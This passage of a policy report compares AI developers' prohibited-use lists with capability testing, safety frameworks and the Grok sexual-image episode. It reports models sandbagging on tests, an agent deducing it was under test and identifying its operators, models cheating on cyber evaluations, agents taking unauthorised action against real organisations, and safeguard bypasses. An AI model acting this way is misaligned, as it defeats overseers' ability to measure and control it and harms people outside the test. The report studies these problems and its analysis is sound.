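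A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing too much, and one that refuses everything would get a perfect score. A refusal score therefore means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Klyman quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, which describes a test of this.

Refusals are also fragile. Klyman cites research in which unusual wording or further training led models to answer requests they would normally decline. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated technique that gets past even the best-defended systems. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards.

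Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave a model working alone a score of zero whenever it refused. This is reasonable for estimating what an ordinary user would get from the model but wrong for estimating C, which is why Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers.

### How many prohibitions have a capability test behind them?

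The dangerous-capability tests in system cards mostly cover a few subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a virology test in its work on chemical and biological weapons. The company's card for the 5.1 versions reports hacking tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also covers automated AI research and the risk that the model acts against people's wishes. OpenAI (2026) assessed GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement.

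The table compares these subjects with 20 prohibited uses that Klyman's survey discusses, including the five most common. The last column is a judgement about what evaluators would need to measure.

| Prohibited uses | Matching subject in both companies' capability tests? | What a capability test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Yes, hacking | Whether the model can write working attacks |
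| Weapons | Partly, chemical and biological weapons | How much the model improves people's plans or laboratory work |
| Scams, spam, impersonation | No | How many more people fall for the deception, or how much cheaper it becomes |
| Misinformation, political content | No | How far the model changes people's beliefs or votes |
| Privacy violations, surveillance | No | Whether the model can identify, locate or track people |
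| Harassment, hate speech, discrimination, violent content, pornography, child sexual exploitation | No | Mostly how much more of it people could produce, since the basic ability is seldom in doubt |
| Medical advice, legal and financial advice | No | How often the advice is wrong, which is a risk of reliance more than misuse |
| Illicit drugs, eating disorders, plagiarism | No | What the model adds to information and services that people can already find |

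Only two of the 20 prohibitions have a matching subject, and neither is among the five most common. The match for weapons is partial because the subject leaves out most of the ordinary weapons the ban covers, such as guns. A "No" means that the use falls outside the subjects named above, but a developer may still test whether its model refuses such requests.

AISI has run some of the missing tests. It has measured how text models could assist with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, and has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. This work shows that evaluators can study the more common harms.

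Leaving a prohibited use untested isn't always a mistake. Almost any language model can write an insult, so a developer doesn't need a trial with hundreds of people to know that its model can do what its harassment clause prohibits. No responsible tester would push a model to produce sexual images of children as well as it can. Expert time is scarce, and evaluators have good reason to spend it on the harms that could kill the most people.

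The gap matters more for uses where ability varies widely between models. One image model may produce a convincing likeness of a private person from a single photograph, while another can't produce a recognisable face. One chatbot may work out where a holiday picture was taken, while another can only guess. Without a test, a developer can't tell whether its bans on impersonation and surveillance cover things its model can't do or things it does very well.

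Both companies also test whether their models can speed up AI research, though their lists don't directly prohibit this use. The closest clauses are business rules against training other models on the outputs or building a competing service. Someone who used a model to make a rival's AI research much faster might break these rules, but so would a small company that built a harmless competing chatbot.

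### Tests that come out too low

Evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices did not get everything they could from the models. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells might have got them better advice. But the participants who used models most were no more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

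Results also depend on how much computation a model is allowed. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task in its time-horizon tests and up to 100 million on the cyber ranges. It thought that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million. A low limit lets evaluators compare old and new models, but it understates what the new ones can do.

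AISI responds by publishing the limit and running other tests with a much higher one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators can't find a model's absolute ceiling, because somebody could always spend more or find a better method. They suggest asking instead what a person with a certain amount of money, skill and time could get out of the model. This question fits the idea of material help well, and Amazon's attacker with $7,500 is an example. The answer depends on guessing the attacker's resources correctly, and a state intelligence service would have far more than that.

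Tests can also be too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the remaining one too after AISI removed the limit. When a model completes every task, the test gives only a minimum for its ability. Gupta and colleagues came to a similar view of expert-level instruction. Their model reached that level for all four types of weapon, so it no longer separates the dangerous cases from the others.

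The obvious remedy is harder tests, and AISI is building new ranges with active defences. But the longest task in its present set is 12 hours, so a single attempt takes an expert at least a day and a half of working time. If time horizons keep doubling every few months, evaluators will soon need tasks that take experts weeks, and they will be able to run only a few of them. AISI already has only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

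### Models that notice the test

A capability test is accurate only if the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look less able than it is. It might also behave unusually well on a test of refusals, which would make it look safer than it is.

Models can find out a lot about where they are running. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows that an agent can discover that it is being tested, but not that it would then hide its abilities.

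Cheating is a more common problem in AISI's published work, and it can raise scores rather than lower them. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a badly protected file, its score overstates its skill at the intended task. The cheating may also reveal a skill that the evaluators weren't trying to measure.

Evaluators can read the record of what an agent did instead of relying on its final score, and AISI has released software to help with this. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where one team has to find out what another has hidden. Further training on the task may also get a model that is holding back to show what it can do. None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score that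 passes a check for cheating.

Testing strong agents has also become risky. Evaluators have to give a model realistic tools to see its full abilities, and those tools make it harder to contain. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. In its card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

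### Abilities gained after release

Even a perfect test shows only what a model can do on one day with one set of tools. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, distinguish three ways a system can improve without any change to the basic model.

| Source of improvement | What changes | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| More computation at the time of use | The model produces longer reasoning or makes more attempts | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens |
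| A better system around the model | Someone adds tools, instructions or other agents | Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw |
| Restricted assets | Someone adds secret data, special equipment or expert knowledge | A government connects a model to classified information about weapons |

Better systems probably cause developers the most trouble. Building one costs far less than training a model, and once somebody publishes a good design, anyone can copy it. A developer can test the common designs before release but can't predict everything that thousands of customers will build. Testing with restricted assets is even harder because the developer doesn't have them, although few attackers do either.

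Goemans and colleagues argue that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level, even if they don't raise the highest level that anyone can reach. They accept that many of the most impressive systems use the strongest models available, which supports the objection that the basic model still sets the limit. They also still want developers to test models before release. For C, the increase in the number of people matters more, since material help depends on what ordinary attackers can do.

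Developers can also change the model itself without releasing a new product. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer version with the same name, which became the first model to complete both cyber ranges. A reader who saw only the first result would have underestimated the model.

Anyone can make such changes to a model with open weights. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. That supports Epoch's warning about models such as Evo 2.

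Evaluators say that testing should continue after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, then test their released models again. They also want better forecasts of how much a model will gain from extra computation. Those gains follow fairly regular patterns, but Goemans and colleagues admit that gains from better systems are harder to predict. Repeated testing is practical for a company that runs its own model, because the company can add safeguards when a result gets worse. A company that has released the weights can still learn that the model has become more dangerous, but it can't recall the copies.

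Tests of closed models give some warning about open ones. AISI found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not match the more recent jump in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. If they do, an ability that evaluators first measure in a model with a long prohibited-use list could appear within months in one that, like DeepSeek V4, has no list.

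## Do the rules change when capabilities change?

AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every few months. Prohibited-use lists change much more slowly. Anthropic revises its policy about once a year, and OpenAI has revised its own four times since the start of 2024. Both companies publish the dates of their revisions, so readers can compare each revision with what tests had found about the company's models at the time.

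### Seven revisions and the reasons for them

OpenAI explains each policy revision in a sentence or two in a changelog. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023 and compares the latest two. Anthropic gave its reasons for the 2024 revision in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* and for the latest one in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* covers the revision in between.

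| In force from | Developer | Reason the company gave | Nearest finding about its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Clearer wording and more guidance for particular services | Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave at most mild help in finding information on biological threats |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | More detail on who must comply, conditions for high-risk uses, disclosure duties | Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below the level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards |
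| January 2025 | OpenAI | Clarifying prohibitions under applicable laws | OpenAI rated o3-mini "medium" risk, which allowed its release |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Risks from agents and hacking, and narrower rules on politics | Since May, Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave serious help with weapons |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | One set of policies for all products | Since August, OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology |
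| November 2026 | Anthropic | New capabilities, customer feedback and new patterns of misuse | The 5.1 models of September needed extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Clarifying rules on training other models, young people and high-stakes uses, and adding rules on national security | In September, GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level |

The table counts Anthropic's two texts of June 2024 as one revision.

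Neither company cited a test result or a capability threshold for any of the seven rule changes. Anthropic explained two of them partly by its models' growing abilities, but only in general terms and together with misuse it had observed. OpenAI cited the law as the reason for one. The other four were mainly about wording, products or customers, including government customers.

Sorting the revisions this way takes some judgement. In its January 2024 changelog, OpenAI wrote only that its policies had become clearer and more specific. It didn't mention deleting the ban on "military and warfare", though it told reporters that it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic announced its 2024 revision alongside a new plan for business teams and the opening of its chatbot to users in the European Union, so business and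 legal considerations may both have contributed to the new conditions on high-risk uses.

OpenAI's latest revision is the hardest to classify. It adds a safety argument about safeguards to the rule against training rival models on OpenAI's outputs, and makes the rule much more detailed. OpenAI forbids customers to write training tasks, grade answers or filter data for such a model, even if somebody else trains it. The argument is reasonable, but the rule applies equally to weak and dangerous rival models, which a rule designed around capability would treat differently.

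A prohibited-use list needs revision only when a model can do a new kind of thing, or when an existing clause turns out to be too vague or too strict. If a policy already forbids developing biological weapons, the developer has nothing to add when its model becomes good at biology. A low count for measured capability therefore doesn't prove that the lists are out of date. A better test is whether their wording has kept up with new kinds of use.

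### What changed in the wording

Both companies have changed their rules on agents more than their explanations suggest. OpenAI's October 2025 text banned automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The 2026 text bans automating high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions. If an agent files someone's visa application without asking them to check it, the new rule applies. The older rule might not, because the agent hasn't decided whether the person gets a visa. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this change only as clarifying the requirements for high-stakes uses.

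Anthropic went further and wrote rules for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval. The rules cover six kinds of "High-risk Physical Actions", such as steering a vehicle where people may be present, operating machinery that could crush someone, and adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to Anthropic fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. Something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose, so that a robot arm can't exceed its safe speed even if Claude sends it a bad command.

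Anthropic published these rules on 8 October 2026. A month later, it launched Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version had scored 27.6%. Anthropic ran the test itself and doesn't connect the result to the new rules. Still, this is the closest match in the two histories between a measured gain in ability and a new restriction, although the restriction came first, which is unusual.

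Only one of the 14 entries in OpenAI's changelog since February 2021 mentions something a model could do. That entry, from August 2021, describes an update with information about code generation. OpenAI released Codex, its first model for writing software, the same month.

The same entries record a change in the opposite direction. Until late 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit applications built on its models for review. It stopped making them wait for approval that October, and in November it replaced registration with monitoring for violations. ChatGPT came out a few weeks later. Checks on customers became lighter while the models were improving, probably because OpenAI could not review every application by hand for a mass-market product. OpenAI's 2026 policy requires prior approval again, but only for national security and law enforcement work and for businesses that resell direct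 access to its models.

Observed misuse has affected the lists more clearly than tests have. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* states that the company updates its policy "based on how our models are being used in practice". Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. In response, it gathered rules scattered across four subjects into one section on deceptive campaigns. Most of that conduct was already forbidden, but the section includes a ban on planting misleading content in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on, a misuse few people would have thought of before chatbots began answering questions from the web.

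Adding rules in response to misuse keeps a list realistic, since each new clause covers something people actually do. The drawback is that the misuse has to happen before the rule is written. That is tolerable for fake reviews but not for a pathogen, where the first case could be the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

Some revisions loosened the rules even though models were improving. Neowin reports that Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political content in 2025 with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses. The 2026 text dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", and Rijo also notes that the high-risk list no longer includes automatically generated content for publication. Nothing suggests that Claude had become worse at writing political messages. Anthropic changed its mind about which political uses are harmful, which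 no one could determine by testing the model's capabilities.

Political pressure can also fail to change a list. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Anthropic kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in February 2026, although the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk for doing so.

### Health: a contradiction or a conditional permission?

In health care, developers have a reason to relax their rules as models become more capable. The main danger is that people rely on bad advice, and better models give less of it. Developers also have a commercial reason, because many people want health advice from AI.

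Davidson and colleagues compared the terms they had collected in November 2025 with two products launched in January 2026. OpenAI stated in its service terms that its products were "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". It then launched ChatGPT Health, saying that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic's terms classed health care as a high-risk use that needs human oversight. The company then launched Claude for Healthcare, which connects to clinical databases, and promoted it for coordinating patient care, running clinical trials and reviewing prior authorisations (insurers' advance approval of treatments).

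Davidson and colleagues call OpenAI's terms "somewhat at odds" with its product, and describe Anthropic's launch as a strategic shift towards selling in a field its terms treat with caution. Calling Anthropic's launch a contradiction would be too strong, because its policy sets conditions on "high-risk" uses and has never forbidden them. A hospital may use Claude to suggest a treatment if a qualified person reviews the suggestion, has the authority to change it, and tells the patient that AI was involved.

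OpenAI's position is more awkward. The statement about intended use doesn't forbid anything, and the next sentence in the terms makes users responsible for complying with the law. The statement probably has a legal purpose, because whether a regulator treats software as a medical device often depends on what its maker intends it to do. But somebody who describes a lump to ChatGPT Health wants something very close to a diagnosis. As the model gets better at using the details people provide, there is less difference between explaining what lumps can mean and telling a person what theirs probably is.

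Both companies changed their conditions after the launches.

| | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No professional advice, such as medical advice, without appropriate professional input | No building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved |
| Anthropic | Human review and disclosure for high-risk uses, but only for consumer-facing outputs | Human review and disclosure for advice or decisions about an individual, with no review needed for some wholly favourable decisions |

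OpenAI's new wording is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others. A company that sells a symptom checker must involve a licensed professional, but a person asking about their own symptoms doesn't break the rule. The new wording fits how people use ChatGPT Health much better than the older rule did. OpenAI also forbids customers from suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials.

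Anthropic tightened its conditions in one respect and loosened them in another. The 2026 rule covers an insurer's internal tool for assessing claims, which might have escaped the 2025 rule because no consumer saw its output. But Anthropic now lets an insurer approve care ordered by a clinician, such as a scan, without a person checking Claude's recommendation. If Claude recommends refusing the scan, a qualified person must review the refusal. Approving six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor ordered ten also needs review, because Anthropic doesn't count a partial approval as wholly favourable.

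The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken refusal can leave someone without care, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money and involves a treatment that a clinician has already judged suitable. The exemption also covers a task for which Anthropic had promoted its product. Anthropic says customer feedback influenced the revision, but does not say whether it influenced this exemption.

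The policy is less clear about people who use Anthropic's own chatbot. When Claude interprets someone's symptoms to decide how urgently they need care, the policy treats the result as a high-risk recommendation, which a qualified person must review before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. A clinic that builds Claude into its app can arrange that review, but someone alone at home can't, and its rules bind users, not Anthropic. The policy exempts general information, wellness content and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given.

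Both companies apply the same conditions to their weakest and strongest models. Neither ties those conditions to a test of medical accuracy, although such tests exist. In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. A developer could require human review for a given kind of case and relax the requirement once its model reached a certain score on such cases.

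### How safety frameworks respond to capability

Developers make their main response to dangerous capabilities in a different document, usually called a safety framework. It sets a capability threshold, requires an evaluation to check whether a model has reached it, and specifies safeguards for models that have. The basic rule has this form:

If an evaluation shows that a model has reached threshold T, or cannot rule it out, the developer must put safeguard S in place before releasing the model.

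A prohibited-use list binds users, whereas a framework sets requirements for the developer. A framework can also apply different requirements to a new model without anybody rewriting the text, because it already specifies what is required when a test result crosses the threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 biology access* reports that the company first activated ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. The decision went through four steps.

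1. **Threshold.** A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.
2. **Evaluation.** In one of several tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much.
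3. **Decision.** Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It concluded that it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, and applied the protections as a precaution.
4. **Safeguards.** Anthropic added classifiers that screen conversations in real time for a narrow range of weapons-related content, and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. One of these limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need longer to copy them, and staff would have more time to notice.

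Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42% on the same planning test, and Anthropic left that model at ASL-2, its ordinary level. The framework treated the two models differently, but both were under the same usage policy, so their users had the same prohibitions.

The list changed four months later. The Verge compared the old and new texts in August 2025 and found that Anthropic had added explicit bans on developing biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and high-yield explosives. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this in its summary of the changes. The older text already banned weapons and dangerous materials in general, so the revision made the rule more explicit but probably didn't forbid anything new. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* also mentions the weapons safeguards.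 The revision may be the one case where a measured capability led to a new clause, but Anthropic never said so.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm if someone stole it or misused it inside the company. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines its own "critical capability levels", in September 2025.

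A weakness of these frameworks is that the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also change the requirements. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The change is defensible, because it is extremely difficult to defend against a skilled employee who already has access. But revising a standard just before having to meet it makes the standard less convincing.

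Version 3.0, which followed in February 2026, separates what Anthropic commits to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular risk reports. Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready, partly because competitors had made no equivalent promise. So business affects frameworks too, but a framework ties the developer's decision to a finding that outsiders can ask to see, whereas a company can delete a clause from a usage policy and call the change a clarification.

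### gpt-oss: a short policy and a long test

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Their two-sentence usage policy had only one rule, to comply with all applicable law. Because that rule is a catch-all, P is empty in the test of fit. At the time, OpenAI's policy for its hosted services had dozens of specific prohibitions.

OpenAI focused on measuring C. It assumed somebody would retrain the weights for harmful purposes, so its researchers did this themselves before the release. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make one version with web browser access as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats. They trained another version to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

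Neither version reached the "High" threshold. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was also below "High". The biology version was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

For an open-weight release, this is a much better test than trying the unmodified model. It was also relevant to OpenAI's decision whether to publish the weights, the one thing the company could still control.

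But the approach has gaps. OpenAI did the malicious training only for biology and hacking, so the results don't apply to fraud, harassment or covert surveillance, which the usage policy covers only where the law does. Comparing a model with existing open models also lets risk build up gradually. Every release can pass if it adds only a little to what is already available, even when the total increase over two years is large. The result also depends on 2025 training methods, and someone with better methods can apply them to the same weights today.

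### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: one model, two kinds of access

Tests can also lead a developer to restrict access. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it was releasing the model in two forms because of its powerful capabilities. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos initially went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic used the same arrangement for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on 9 November.

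Anthropic says it restricts Fable 5.2 because of the model's capabilities. It states that the model has enough knowledge of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could misuse it to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same kind of reason for limiting the other form to vetted organisations.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
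|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Paying subscribers and developers | Organisations that pass a verification programme |
| What happens to a flagged question about hacking | An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in most applications | Approved security teams get the stronger model's own abilities |
| What happens to a flagged question about biology | Claude Opus 5 answers in most applications | Approved life scientists get the stronger model's own abilities |
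| Usage policy | Anthropic's general policy | Anthropic's general policy, plus the programme's eligibility criteria |

Sending a flagged question to a weaker model is a more precise safeguard than refusing to answer. A student who asks how a virus enters a cell still gets an answer, from a model that would be less useful to somebody designing a weapon. The user loses some capability, but only for that question. Developers who build on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

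The safeguards seem to have little effect on performance in other fields. On a test of agents doing scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Biologists were affected more at first. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August to reduce false alarms, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, estimates that the number of rerouted biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which some companies with confidential data may find harder to accept than any clause in the usage policy.

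OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, two access tiers for approved cyberdefenders doing work that a system's owner has explicitly authorised, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

Access controls, like prohibited-use lists, have to be updated as models change. Anthropic published scores showing how quickly a restricted ability can reach another model in the same range.

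| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 is the model Anthropic recommends for everyday work. With its safeguards off, it beats Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only in September and restricted it to vetted users. Anthropic therefore has to apply safeguards to Opus 5.5 as well, and it offers security teams access to Opus 5.5's advanced hacking abilities through the same verification programme. A rule that named "Mythos" as the dangerous model would have been out of date within about two months, but the usage policy needed no change because its ban on unauthorised hacking already applied to every model.

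## What happens when a model readily does what its list forbids?

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. xAI's January 2025 policy already forbade the worst of these images. It let people use the service as they saw fit, provided they used it "to be a good human", obeyed the law and respected the company's guardrails. Its examples of illegal activity included violating someone's privacy, showing people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", and sexualising or exploiting children. Users who broke the policy could lose their accounts.

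The list was less clear about a very common request, to edit a picture of a clothed woman so that she appeared in a bikini. Many people would call the result sexual, but few would call it pornographic. The privacy clause might have covered it, depending on local law, but no clause required her consent.

### How much did Grok produce?

Grok has an account on X, the social network owned by the same company. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace a surge in these posts to 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine.

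Three groups estimated how many images were sexual. Conger and colleagues made one estimate for *The New York Times* and also report one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. The third is in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (5 January 2026).

| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
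| *The New York Times* | 525,000, sorted by two AI models and partly checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid | About 65%, or just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53%, of which 81% showed women |

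The figures agree better than they seem to. AI Forensics' two percentages imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. The Center's higher figure includes men and children and is based on a broad definition. The best-supported figure is therefore about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

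The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With a count that small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That claim is too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of the range rather than its lower end, and a court might not class every sexualised image as abuse material.

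These estimates don't measure how many images broke xAI's policy. Musk's bikini picture would meet the Center's definition, although he shared it himself. The estimates also exclude any images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

Davidson and colleagues note that when users asked Grok to undress someone, it sometimes produced an image of the person in a small bikini instead. Something in the system was blocking full nudity in these cases, but Grok still produced a milder version of the forbidden image.

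### Changes to the rules and changes to the system

X first responded by restating the rule, warning that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports that journalists who asked about the problem initially got only the reply "legacy media lies". The company then changed the service twice in a week.

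| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Warned users against making illegal content | None, since the policy already forbade it |
| 8 January | Limited image creation through Grok's account on X to paying users | Access |
| 14 January | Blocked that account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and blocked some image generation by location | Safeguard |
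| By July | Named "undressing or nudifying real persons" in the policy | Rule |

The German broadcaster DW reports that the first block of 14 January applied to all users, including paying ones. The block by location was narrower, because it applied only where such images are illegal. It was in effect a technical version of a catch-all clause and had the same weakness, because a woman's protection depended on the law where the person making the picture was.

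None of the January measures removed Grok's ability to make the images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. In the test of fit, C (the harmful uses the model can materially help with) hadn't changed, because the company had only made the images harder to get through Grok's account.

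Other ways to get sexualised images from Grok remained available for months. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated content was still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualised images even after users said that the people shown had not consented.

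xAI's current policy closes an earlier gap on bikini images with a new clause that forbids altering a real person's likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context", which covers far more than pornography. It is unclear when xAI added the clause. Davidson and colleagues found no term on intimate images made without consent when they collected the policy in November 2025, and the tracking site ConductAtlas had recorded the clause by July 2026 in *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons*.

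Better wording would probably not have prevented the surge. The old policy plainly banned sexualising children, and Grok made such images anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) describes this as an apparent violation of xAI's policy. But the policy binds users, and the company's own account published the pictures.

Staffing is a more likely explanation. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. X was also slow to remove images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct URL could still open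 the image.

### What regulators have done since

Some governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. California announced an investigation on 14 January, the same day as X's technical blocks.

The UK case shows how long a full investigation takes. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January and had made no finding by 14 October. That day, it narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). If Ofcom finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before it decides. It can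 fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case covers the X service, not images that people made in Grok's separate app.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok. In one report, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X left out the part of its service that caused the trouble, which undermines any system that relies on self-assessment.

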